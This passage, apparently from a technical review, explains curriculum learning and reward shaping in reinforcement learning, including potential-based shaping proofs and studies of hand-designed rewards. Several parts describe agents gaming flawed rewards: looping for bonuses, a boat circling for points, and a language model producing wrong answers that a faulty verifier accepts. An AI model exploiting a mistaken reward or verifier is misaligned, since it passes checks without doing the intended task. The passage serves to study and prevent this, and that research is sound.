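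Li and colleagues compared two curricula with plain GRPO and with a fixed easy-to-hard order based on the model's success rates before training. The first curriculum always used problems that the model answered correctly three to five times out of eight. The second began with problems it answered correctly five to seven times, then moved to four to six, three to five, two to four, and finally one to three. Each move came when accuracy on a separate set of problems stopped improving, and training restarted from the best version of the model so far.

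| Training procedure | Average test accuracy over three runs |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 64.44% |
| Medium difficulty throughout (3–5 right out of 8) | 64.49% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 65.22% |
| Staged curriculum, up to 2–4 right out of 8 | 65.91% |
| Staged curriculum, after 100 more updates at 1–3 right | 64.05% |

Keeping the problems at medium difficulty, where advantages are largest according to the derivation, worked no better than plain GRPO. The staged curriculum beat both in every run, even though the comparison favoured the other procedures. Li and colleagues used those procedures' highest test scores from any point in training, but chose the staged model without looking at the test scores. The improvement was small, however, at about 19 more correct answers than plain GRPO on a test of 1,319 problems.

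Progress stopped in the hardest band, where all three runs lost between 1.3 and 2.2 points. A lack of signal can't explain this, because the band excludes groups in which every answer is wrong. With two right answers out of eight, the average size of the advantage is still 87 percent of its maximum. Li and colleagues conclude that the problems had become too difficult.

Overtraining may be part of the explanation. In two of the three runs, the model's accuracy on held-out problems from the previous band had peaked and then fallen, by 9 and 12 points, over the next 100 updates in that band. The program discarded those updates before moving on, but training on the hardest band may have caused the same kind of decline. A fairer comparison would train one copy of the model for another 100 updates in the old band and another copy for 100 updates in the new band, then test both.

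The experiment also showed how quickly difficulty ratings go out of date. Li and colleagues followed 1,495 problems through a run of plain GRPO, and of the 270 that started at medium difficulty, only 56 were still at that level at the end. Even so, the fixed order, which used only the original ratings, beat the medium-difficulty curriculum, which used fresh ones. Moving on to harder problems may therefore matter more than measuring difficulty precisely, if such small differences hold up elsewhere.

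Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found no consistent benefit from ordering problems. They trained several small and medium-sized models on artificial arithmetic and logic problems, either in random order or with various curricula, using the same number of updates. In one test, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on problems with one to five reasoning steps. Its accuracy on problems with eleven or more steps rose from 3 percent to 27 percent with random order and 28 percent with a curriculum.

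The negative result is compatible with Beliaev's large gains. Before training, the Llama model already solved 95 percent of the one-step problems and 39 percent of the five-step ones, so a random mixture gave it plenty of successes to learn from. It could learn first from the problems it sometimes solved, then begin to solve the others as it improved. Successes were much rarer at first in Beliaev's problem set and in *Montezuma's Revenge*. A curriculum seems to help a lot when the agent can solve few problems at first, and to add little or nothing when the training set already covers a range of difficulty. Mordig and colleagues note that their findings might not extend to larger models or less artificial problems, and that a curriculum might still speed up learning without changing the final accuracy.

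### What a curriculum requires, and what it can't fix

A reverse curriculum depends on being able to put the agent in almost any state. This is usually easy in a simulator but often impractical with a physical robot, because somebody would have to set up thousands of half-finished attempts. Florensa and colleagues also assume that random actions can lead from the finished state back to every starting point. This assumption fails in DoorKey because no action can relock a door, so random actions from the green square would never lead back to the starting points with a locked door. The designer would have to write those by hand.

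Even where random actions can reach every starting point, they may reach some more often than others. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, warn that a biased set of starting points can slow the expansion or make the policy too specialised. They reduce the problem by training several agents at once and periodically swapping the networks that estimate how good the agents' actions are.

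Language models can begin from any piece of text, so resets are easy, but somebody has to supply the solutions. Beliaev's method needs a reference solution for every hard problem, and there may be none for the problems a developer most wants the model to solve. Curricula that only select problems don't need solutions, but they need an estimate of difficulty and enough problems at the right level.

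What the agent learns on easy versions may also fail to carry over to harder ones. In the experiment by Mordig and colleagues, the Llama model trained in random order solved 90 percent of five-step problems, 60 percent of ten-step problems and 27 percent of longer ones. An easy version can also reward a habit that fails on the full task. If a ring is already on the peg, the arm only has to push down, but pushing down doesn't work if the ring is beside the peg. A model that has seen most of a solution might be able to guess the answer without following the argument. Moving the starting point back to the beginning exposes such habits, but the agent then has to unlearn them.

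Like better exploration, a curriculum does not correct a wrong reward. If the block-stacking agent started with the red block just above the blue one, it would probably learn to lower the block into place, but it could still switch to flipping the block once episodes started with it on the table. With a faulty verifier, a model trained with AdaPrefix-GRPO might learn to produce more of the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The program would then shorten the prefixes as though the model had improved at mathematics.

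## The case for shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

When a designer has no easier versions of a task and can't start the agent partway through, the obvious step is to reward progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. They report, in a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Each lap brought a reward on the stretch towards the goal and no penalty on the way back.

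The remedy is to charge as much for retreat as the reward pays for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the exact rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher in states that seem closer to success. On every step from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

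Ng and colleagues proved that this extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks. People who favour potential-based shaping accept that a sparse reward needs supplementing, but they want a guarantee that the addition won't change the task. The designer can then guess at what counts as progress, because a bad guess slows training but doesn't make the reward wrong.

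### A bonus that cancels around a loop

Suppose an agent starts in state A, where its only move is to B. From B it can go back to A or go to the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor, gamma, is 0.9. Going straight to the goal gives a return of 0.9, because the reward is delayed by one step, and moving between A and B forever gives a return of 0.

A designer who wants to speed up learning might add a bonus of 1 for every entry to B, or assign B a potential of 1 and the other states a potential of 0.

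| | Original reward | Bonus of 1 for entering B | Potential of 1 at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step from A to B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Step from B to A | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Step from B to the goal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Return from finishing | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Return from looping forever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, looping gives a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² and so on, which adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. The agent therefore does best by never finishing. With the potential, entering B gives a reward of 0.9, and going back a step later gives −1, which is −0.9 after discounting, so the loop's return is zero. Finishing gives a return of 0.9, the same as without shaping.

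The same cancellation happens on any path. Over three steps, through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. Only the two ends of the sum remain, which is why mathematicians call it a telescoping sum. After T steps, the shaped return G′ and the original return G satisfy

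G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode never ends, gamma is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. The other term, Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent starts, which the policy doesn't influence. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount, and the policy that was best before is still best. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the proof in this form and compares the potential to height in physics. The energy a climber gains against gravity depends on the heights at the two ends of the path, not on the route.

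The gamma in the formula is essential. If a designer used the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and set the potential of B to 3, the agent would gain 3 by entering B and lose 3 (2.7 after discounting) by going back one step later. Looping would then return 1.58, more than the 1.2 from finishing.

Potential-based shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of all policies. Klassen notes that a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is therefore nearly optimal under the original. Shaping is an exception to the result that practically every useful proxy is hackable, because that result applies to proxies that rank policies differently from the true reward.

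### In what sense the formula is necessary

A designer can multiply a reward by a positive constant and add a potential-based term without changing the best policy. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change may produce a worse policy unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task. Every extra reward that isn't potential-based therefore does harm in some task, but it may be harmless in the task at hand. For example, the bonus of 0.15 for entering the second square of the corridor is not potential-based, and walking straight to the dock was still the best policy.

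The converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about how actions lead from one state to another. Designers usually know something, such as that a robot can't jump across a room. Jenner and colleagues showed that even when the designer knows certain moves are impossible, potential-based shaping is still the only additive method that is always safe. Their proof requires that, wherever two next states are possible, the agent might have one action that leads to the first and another that leads to the second. They have in mind cases such as a grid world in which the designer doesn't know where the walls are.

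If the designer knows exactly how the environment behaves, other extra rewards are also safe. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe the full set in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). A changed reward keeps the same best policies if the designer can assign each state a value that the originally best actions achieve exactly and all other actions fall short of. Checking this requires knowing the best actions, so the condition is of little use to someone still trying to solve the task.

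Jenner and colleagues' analysis also provides a quick way to spot an unsafe bonus. A potential-based reward must give the same discounted total on any two paths with the same start, end and length. The corridor robot collects the bonus of 0.2 if it steps from A to B and back, but nothing if it spends those two steps pushing against the wall at A. The totals differ, so the bonus isn't potential-based and needs further checking.

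### What the agent gains

If shaping leaves the ranking of policies alone, its benefit must come from the timing of the rewards. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found a precise description of that benefit. Many agents keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent takes an action, receives a reward r, arrives in s′ and moves its estimate part of the way towards

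r + γ × (the highest Q-value in s′).

Wiewiora compared two such learners. One starts with ordinary estimates and receives shaping rewards. The other gets no shaping rewards, but its starting estimate for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s).

In the small task, suppose the ordinary estimates are all 0 and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. When the shaped learner first steps from A to B, it receives 0.9 and its estimates at B are 0, so its target is 0.9. The other learner receives 0 but its estimates at B are 1, so its target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Both raise their estimate for that step from 0 to 0.45. Wiewiora proved by induction that if the two learners have the same experiences, all their later updates match too.

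The two learners' estimates for a state always differ by Φ(s) for every action. Most agents choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, so the two learners also behave identically. The result extends to several related learning methods.

Sutton and Barto would put hints in the agent's initial estimates rather than in the reward. For agents that store their estimates in a table, a potential-based reward is equivalent to such a hint, so the two approaches don't conflict. This equivalence also helps explain why the reward is safe, since experience corrects a wrong initial estimate. Wiewiora concludes that designers with a small set of states should set the initial estimates instead of changing the reward. A neural network has no table to fill in, so adding a reward may be easier.

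The best potential is the optimal value function, V*, which gives the best policy's return from each state. In the small task, V* is 0.9 at A, 1 at B and 0 at the goal. With these as potentials, stepping from A to B gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and stepping from B to the goal gives 1 − 1 = 0. Going back to A gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. Any wrong action gives a reward below the 0 for a right one, so the agent can recognise a mistake from the next reward without waiting for the episode to end.

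A designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, so in practice designers approximate it. Ng and colleagues tested this in a grid world where each step gave a reward of −1 and each attempted move succeeded 80 percent of the time, with a random move otherwise. They estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 and used its negative as the potential. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. There, the potential rose with the number of flags collected, from −0.9 times the estimated length of the whole trip with no flags to −0.1 times that length with all four.

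DoorKey could use a similar potential, with one value when the agent holds the key and a higher one when the door is open. If opening the door raised the potential by 0.1, closing it would remove the same amount after discounting, so the agent could no longer gain reward by repeatedly opening and closing it.

None of this shows how much training a hint saves. Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, studied how shaping affects sample complexity, the amount of experience an agent needs to learn a task. They added shaped rewards to a method that explores by seeking novelty, and proved that particular choices of shaping reduce the experience needed without lowering the agent's final performance. Their experiments supported this. Because the benefit depends on the choice of shaping, the result supports giving good hints more than shaping in general.

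Whether the hint is too high or too low also matters. Wiewiora cites earlier work on agents that have to find a goal. If their initial estimates are too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. If the estimates are too high and actions have predictable results, the time grows much more slowly. An agent with high initial estimates keeps trying neglected actions because its estimates for the actions it has already tried have fallen. A designer who is unsure how good a state is should therefore probably guess high.

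### Why a good potential can still mislead at first

An agent's initial Q-values also affect whether it can use a potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent the ideal potential, V*, on a 25 by 25 grid and varied only its initial Q-values. When these were all 1 or all −1, the agent had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. At 1, trying any action lowered its estimate below those of the untried actions, so the agent had to work through all of them. At −1, even a mildly wrong action got a higher estimate than the untried ones, so the agent kept repeating it. At 0, the agent learned quickly but was slow to become reliable. The best initial value was between the reward for a right action, 0, and the slightly lower reward for the least harmful wrong one.

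The reason is visible in the first update. If every estimate starts at Q₀, the target for an action is its shaped reward plus γQ₀. The action's estimate rises only if

shaped reward > (1 − γ)Q₀.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the estimates start at 0, and a step of progress earns an extra shaping reward of 0.5. The total for that step is −0.5, which is below the threshold of 0, so the agent first learns that progress is bad. Adding a constant to the potential of every state can fix this. With gamma at 0.9, subtracting 10 from every potential raises the reward on every ordinary step by 1, because 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. The step of progress now earns 0.5 and a useless step earns 0, so the agent can tell them apart.

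The shift causes a problem at the end of the episode. The designer can't subtract 10 from the potential of a final state, because that potential has to be zero, as the next part of this section explains. Any step that ends the episode therefore gains an extra 10, even if the robot has just fallen down the stairs. The best policy is unchanged, because a longer episode gains an extra 1 on each step before the last, and its extra reward adds up to the same discounted total. But an agent early in training may rush to end its episodes in any way it can. Müller and Kudenko warn that the shift is less useful when episodes are short or when it matters which final state the agent reaches.

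Making the potential larger can also mislead the agent. If B had a potential of 2 in the small task, the final step to the goal would give a reward of 1 − 2 = −1, and an agent with estimates of 0 would lower its estimate of that step the first time it reached the goal. A potential that rises very gradually can also penalize progress. With gamma at 0.9, moving from a potential of 1 to one of 1.1 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. These effects fade with training, but by then the agent may have wasted the experience that the potential was meant to save.

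### Final states, time limits and actions

The telescoping sum leaves two terms, and the proof requires the later one, γᵀΦ(s_T), to vanish. It does if the episode runs forever, but most training episodes stop, and the policy influences where they stop. Shaping can then change the best policy even if the shaping reward has the potential-based form on every step. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. An agent in a state with zero potential should choose the second. With gamma at 0.9, however, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so it chooses the first.

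Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends. An agent that has built up a high potential then loses all of it on the last step. The rule also applies to episodes that time out, which designers can easily forget. A state where one episode times out can keep its usual potential in other episodes.

Without this rule, a slow agent in DoorKey could do better by opening the door and waiting than by reaching the goal. Suppose an open door has a potential of 0.5, the start and the goal have potentials of 0, and there is no discounting. An agent that opens the door and then runs out of time keeps the 0.5. An agent that reaches the goal loses the 0.5 and keeps only the task reward, which is below 0.5 if it used more than 56 percent of the allowed steps. Setting the potential to zero at the time limit removes the incentive to wait.

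Designers may want the potential to depend on the action as well as the state, written Φ(s, a), because advice is often about actions, such as "turn right here". The learned Q-values then differ from the true ones by Φ(s, a), which is no longer the same for every action in a state. The agent has to add the potential back before it compares actions, or the shaping may change which action it chooses.

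Without that correction, good advice can make the agent choose worse actions. At B in the small task, the true Q-values are 1 for going to the goal and 0.81 for going back. Suppose the designer recommends going to the goal by giving that action a potential of 0.5. After enough training, the agent's estimates are 0.5 for going to the goal and 0.81 for going back, so it goes back if it picks the action with the higher estimate. Adding the potential of 0.5 to the estimate for going to the goal restores the correct choice.

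### Advice that doesn't come as a potential

Many useful hints are hard to express as potentials. A person watching a robot can say "good" or "bad" after each move much more easily than assign consistent numbers to every state. Dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA) was designed to convert such comments into potentials automatically. While the agent trains, the program learns a potential whose discounted changes match the adviser's rewards. The agent then receives roughly the rewards the adviser intended, and the method seemed to guarantee that the best policy would stay the same. DPBA's designers believed that if the potential started at zero, the agent would not need to add the potential back when choosing actions.

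Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the mistake in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. When the sum telescopes, the term left over is the current potential, not the initial one. Once the agent has learned anything from the advice, that term differs between actions and can change which one looks best. The original tests did not reveal this because they used only good advice, such as a reward for moving right or down on a grid whose goal was in the bottom right corner. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restored the guarantee, but good advice no longer sped up learning once the correction was applied.

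Their replacement, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), drops potentials and has the agent learn the value of following the advice separately from the value of the task. The agent gives the advice full weight at first when choosing actions, then steadily reduces the weight to zero. If the weight falls by 0.001 per episode, the advice has no influence after 1,000 episodes. Behboudian and colleagues report that PIES sped up learning when the advice was good and still reached the best policy when it was misleading.

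PIES is safe because it eventually removes the advice, so the agent has the same guarantee it would have had with the original reward alone. The designer has to decide in advance how long the advice should last. If the advice ends before the agent can reliably reach the sparse reward, the agent may get stuck again, but if the advice lasts too long, there may not be enough training left to undo bad habits.

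Exploration bonuses can also distract an agent from its task. One way to make them safe is to let the agent collect its bonuses during an episode and subtract them all on the last step. A more general method subtracts each bonus after a set delay. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested both methods and PIES on *Montezuma's Revenge*. None did better than the ordinary Random Network Distillation bonus, although that bonus isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

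Discounting may be part of the reason. A deduction has to be larger than the bonus it cancels, because it comes later. With gamma at 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.1 after 1,000 steps takes a deduction of about 2,300. A deduction that large would be hard for any learner to handle, and it comes long after the action that caused it.

Forbes and colleagues then relaxed the requirement. Potential-based shaping changes the return of every action in a state by the same amount. But the best policy stays the same as long as the best actions still have higher returns than the others, even if the gap changes. At B, going back is worth 0.19 less than going to the goal, so a bonus of 0.18 each time the agent goes back to A would leave the goal as the slightly better choice, even though no potential could produce that bonus.

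Their method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), uses this freedom. The agent estimates the return from the task and the return from bonuses separately. If a bonus would make an inferior action look best, ADOPS reduces it just enough to prevent that. If a bonus elsewhere would draw the agent away from a best action, ADOPS raises the reward for the best action. Otherwise it leaves the bonuses alone, and they can continue throughout training. Forbes and colleagues report that ADOPS outperformed the ordinary exploration bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

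The proof for ADOPS assumes that the agent knows the true values of its actions, but in practice it has only estimates. These are least reliable early in training, before the agent has found much reward, which is also when it most depends on the bonuses. ADOPS also guarantees only that the best policy stays best, whereas potential-based shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies. Skalse and colleagues point out that real learning algorithms often miss the best policy, so preserving the whole ranking may be prudent. ADOPS gives a weaker guarantee in exchange for bonuses that helped in a hard game, and results from more tasks are needed to show whether this trade-off is generally good.

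### Potentials that change during training

DPBA failed partly because its potential changed as the agent learned. Changing potentials are safe in the basic, state-only form if the program always subtracts the same number it added. Suppose B has a potential of 1 when the agent enters and 0.5 when it leaves. If the program subtracts only 0.5, the agent gains a net reward of 0.45 after discounting, and looping is rewarded again. Subtracting the original 1 prevents this.

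Modern training systems make it difficult to ensure that shaping rewards cancel out. Many agents learn repeatedly from past steps stored in a replay buffer. A stored step may carry a shaping reward computed from an old potential, while the step that should cancel it uses a new one. Systems that rescale rewards during training can cause a similar mismatch by applying different scales to a shaping reward and the one that should cancel it.

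*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that adjust rewards during training, including those that use large pretrained models. It separates methods that add to a reward from those that replace it, and examines when the guarantees still hold with replay buffers and reward rescaling. Bahrpeyma treats the relationship between the speed of reward adaptation and the stability of learning as an open problem. The classical theorem covers potentials that stay fixed, so it gives the weakest support to the adaptive methods that many designers now want to use.

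### What the guarantee is worth to a real learner

Because potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, it also preserves any mistakes in the original reward. A designer could give the boat in CoastRunners a potential that rises with progress around the course. Circling in the lagoon would still score more than finishing, because the shaping rewards cancel out and the points for hitting targets remain. The potential might also hide the fault for a while. A weak agent could follow it to the finish line and appear to have learned the race, but a stronger agent would later discover that circling in the lagoon scores more.

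Even with a correct reward, the agent must still find the best policy with limited training. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the damage from a terrible potential as limited, because it wastes exploration and slows learning but leaves the best policy unchanged. That helps only if training continues long enough for the agent to recover. A textbook from the University of Queensland also warns that potential-based shaping can lengthen training as well as shorten it.

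Distance to the goal is a common potential, but it can steer the agent the wrong way. In DoorKey, the square closest to the goal may be on the wrong side of a wall, with the key in the opposite corner. The agent would then lose shaping reward on almost every step towards the key. Florensa and colleagues' robot arm did considerably worse at the key task with a penalty for distance. Turning that penalty into a potential would have left the best policy unchanged, but it would still have encouraged the arm to push straight towards the goal when it needed to turn the key.

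Some learners can't benefit from a correctly implemented potential. GRPO in its usual form compares only the total scores of answers to the same question. These answers all start from the same state, and the potential is zero at the end of each, so shaping changes every total by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). A group of wrong answers therefore still gives no signal. Potentials help agents that learn from the reward at each step, because those agents can respond to a shaping reward before a later step cancels it.

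A developer could break the tie by leaving the final potential above zero for answers that got further. Those answers would then score higher, but the extra score is the same leftover term that changed the best policy in Grześ's example. It amounts to partial credit, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

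## The case for dense rewards designed by hand, and the record of trial and error

Many designers skip potential-based shaping and reward the agent directly for whatever they expect to help. They argue that they know the task. An engineer who has watched a robot arm knock over a dozen cups knows that the hand has to open before it reaches the cup, and can add a small reward for that in one line of code. No theorem guarantees that such a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but practitioners with little training time may accept that risk for faster learning.

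Experience supports dense rewards designed by hand, up to a point. Reddy and colleagues' glider failed to learn when it was rewarded only for its final altitude, but learned quickly when it was rewarded at every step. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, report a similar gain on Acrobot, a standard control task in which a two-part arm with a motor only at its middle joint has to swing its tip above a line. The usual reward is −1 per step until the tip crosses the line. With a reward of roughly the tip's height minus 0.1, all but the crudest version of the learner finished sooner. People came up with the idea of rewarding height, and a computer search chose the formula.

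### How designers build a dense reward

A typical dense reward adds up several terms. One measures distance from the goal, others pay bonuses at milestones, and others charge for waste or damage. For a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad, a designer might write

r = −w₁ × distance − w₂ × speed − w₃ × fuel + milestones,

where the milestones are 10 for each of two legs that touches the pad (paid once), 80 for coming to rest there, and a penalty for crashing. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much one term counts against another, and the designer has to guess them.

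Suppose the first three terms together cost about 1 per step in flight. A careful landing takes 200 steps, a dive into the ground takes 40, and time runs out after 400. Without discounting, the returns depend on the crash penalty:

| What the spacecraft does | Penalty of 50 | Penalty of 300 | Penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lands every time | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Tries to land, crashes half the time | −175 | −300 | −650 |
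| Dives into the ground | −90 | −340 | −1,040 |
| Hovers until time runs out | −400 | −400 | −400 |

With a penalty of 50, diving scores higher than a perfect landing, so the reward is misspecified. A penalty of 1,000 makes landing the best policy, but an agent that still crashes half the time does better by hovering and may stop trying to land. A penalty of 300 avoids both problems for that agent. An agent that lands only one time in ten would average −460 and do better by diving, so the right penalty depends on the learner as well as the task.

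*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) found that in LunarLander, a standard landing task, the best reward weight on distance changed considerably with the learner's settings (hyperparameters), while the best weights on velocity changed less. Tuning the weights and settings together worked at least as well as tuning either alone, and the resulting policies varied much less.

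Most designers set their reward weights by trial and error, raising the crash penalty when the spacecraft dives and lowering it when the spacecraft hovers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year, half of them most recently for a robotics task. Twenty-two of them (92 percent) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Eighteen judged a reward by watching the trained agent, and only two by scoring example episodes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight sanity checks to rewards from driving researchers, who had also refined them by trial and error.

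The survey also asked why practitioners had made changes. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent had stopped improving, and seven because it had found a loophole. Eleven had changed the algorithm or its settings when progress stalled. In this small sample, designers therefore changed the reward more often to make it easier to learn from than to make it correct, and each such change could introduce a new loophole.

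### Why the best reward for learning may differ from the task metric

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) make the theoretical case for designing a reward separate from the task metric. They start with a particular agent, a set of possible rewards and a range of environments. For each reward, they let the agent learn in those environments and score its whole lifetime on the task metric. The optimal reward is the one with the highest average score. Early mistakes count towards the score, so a reward that speeds up learning can score higher than using the task metric as the reward.

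They tested the idea in a grid world called Hungry-Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry except on the step after it eats, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Drinking quenches its thirst, which returns with probability 10 percent on each step. The score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry, so drinking alone doesn't raise it.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned one value to each combination of hunger and thirst. The best was:

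| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Rewarding only the task metric, with a positive value when the agent wasn't hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one also gave a lower value to being both hungry and thirsty than to being only hungry. The ideal difference was only 0.04. Some reward functions that valued quenched thirst more highly kept the agent from being thirsty but stopped it from eating enough.

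In a second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to find food, but no food appeared for the first 10,000 of its 20,000 steps. The best reward was slightly higher for a half-open box than for a closed one. An agent trained on it learned to open boxes during those first 10,000 steps and could eat as soon as food appeared.

However, an exhaustive search found these rewards, and a person might not have. Few people would assign a reward of 1.0 for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. The results show that rewards better than the task metric exist for a limited learner, but not that experts can write them.

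The advantage also shrinks as the learner improves. Sorg and colleagues studied an agent that hunted for worms in three short corridors by planning a fixed number of steps ahead. They added a reward for actions it hadn't taken recently and tuned the reward's weight for each planning depth. The added reward helped at intermediate depths, sometimes as much as planning two steps further. It made no difference to an agent that didn't plan at all, or to one that could plan the eight steps needed to reach any worm.

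In another version, the agent could see a worm only when it was on the same square. It ate less than one worm per 100,000 steps when trained on the designer's reward alone, and about 7 per 100 steps with the extra reward. An agent that kept track of where it had already looked ate about 12 per 100 steps. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without these limits would gain nothing from a separate reward. The practitioners' case is therefore strongest for weak learners, and a reward they worked hard to tune may lose its value when they switch to a better learner.

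### Rewards that work for one learner and fail for another

A designer who tunes a reward by trial and error always tests it on a particular learner. Booth and colleagues asked whether this leads to overfitting, a term borrowed from statistics, where it describes a model that fits its own data too closely. A reward is overfitted to a learner if some other reward does worse with that learner but better across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments.

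They used a version of Hungry-Thirsty with 200-step episodes. Each reward again had four values, written here in the order hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither, so the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. They drew the values from nine numbers between −1 and 1 and removed rewards that plainly favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards.

They trained ten agents on each reward by Q-learning, at three discount factors and two learning rates (how far each update moves the agent's estimates). Testing all 5,196 rewards on slower methods that use neural networks would have taken too long, so for those methods they used 107 expert-written rewards that described the task correctly in its easier layouts. They scored each reward by how much the agents ate over all of training, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of rewards in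 the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs.

| Learners compared | Rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C (two neural-network methods) | 107 | 0.25 |
| Five other pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

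A tau of 0.07 means that the rankings agreed on between 53 and 54 percent of pairs, barely more than chance. Which of two rewards did better at a discount factor of 0.99 therefore barely predicted which would do better at 0.8. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], for example, led to about 12,600 fed steps over training at 0.99 and about 94,300 at 0.8, averaged over 1,000 runs.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since an average of ten runs is imprecise. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN, another neural-network method, and 107 with A2C. When Booth and colleagues repeated the comparison 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C. The gap was still large but smaller than in the first result, because differences tend to be exaggerated when researchers pick out the most extreme case. The correlation between two batches of runs with identical settings would be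 a useful baseline for the table.

The follow-up runs also identified a reward that carried over fairly well, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. It came first at a discount factor of 0.99 and, in 1,000 further runs, also beat the rewards that had come first at 0.8 and, narrowly, at 0.5. But it fell well behind the best reward at the higher learning rate, with about 54,000 fed steps to 77,000. This reward is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. Because every episode has the same length, subtracting a constant doesn't change the best policy. With PPO and A2C, the unaltered task metric came first among the 107 rewards. Hungry-Thirsty is easy enough that an agent often finds food by chance, so this doesn't settle what to do when success is very rare. But it suggests trying a rescaled task metric before adding terms to it.

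### What thirty experts wrote

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people they counted as experts design rewards for the same task. Each had used or studied reinforcement learning in research or had passed a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had 55 minutes to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a bonus for those whose agents finished in the top ten. All but one shaped the reward, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the task metric. Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards.

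Booth and colleagues checked whether each submitted reward described the task by calculating its best policy directly, so weak learning couldn't affect the result. Sixteen of the 30 rewards (53 percent) failed in at least one layout of the grid. Twenty-five were correct in the easy layout, where food and water were in adjacent corners, so at least 11 people wrote a reward that worked there but failed in the hard layout, where food and water were in opposite corners. Testing only in the easy layout would not have revealed those errors.

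The overfitting figure is less reliable. Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to retrain agents on every reward written by the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easy layout. They counted a submission as overfitted if a discarded reward by the same person produced at least 20,000 more fed steps with any of the three algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 submissions (68 percent) met this criterion. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with DDQN and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

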